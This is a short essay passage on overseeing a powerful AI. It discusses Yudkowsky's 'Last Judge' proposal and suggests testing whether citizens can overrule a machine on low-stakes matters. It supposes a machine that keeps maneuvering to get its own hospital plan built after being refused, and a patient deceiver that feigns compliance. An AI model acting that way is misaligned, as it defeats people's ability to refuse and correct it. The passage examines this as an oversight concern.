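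Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future the machine was about to bring about and approve or reject it. But he recognized that a good future might horrify the judge, who might then reject it. Much of modern America would have horrified Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists. The judge would also have to trust the machine's description of the future.

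People could learn more by overruling the machine early, on matters where a mistake would do little harm, and seeing how it responded. If a town's citizens rejected the machine's plan for their hospital, it might explain its objections once and then help build the one they chose, or it might keep finding ways to get its own built. Helping them wouldn't prove that it was kind, since a patient deceiver would do the same. But the citizens would learn whether they could still refuse it, which the Inquisitor never lets his people find out.
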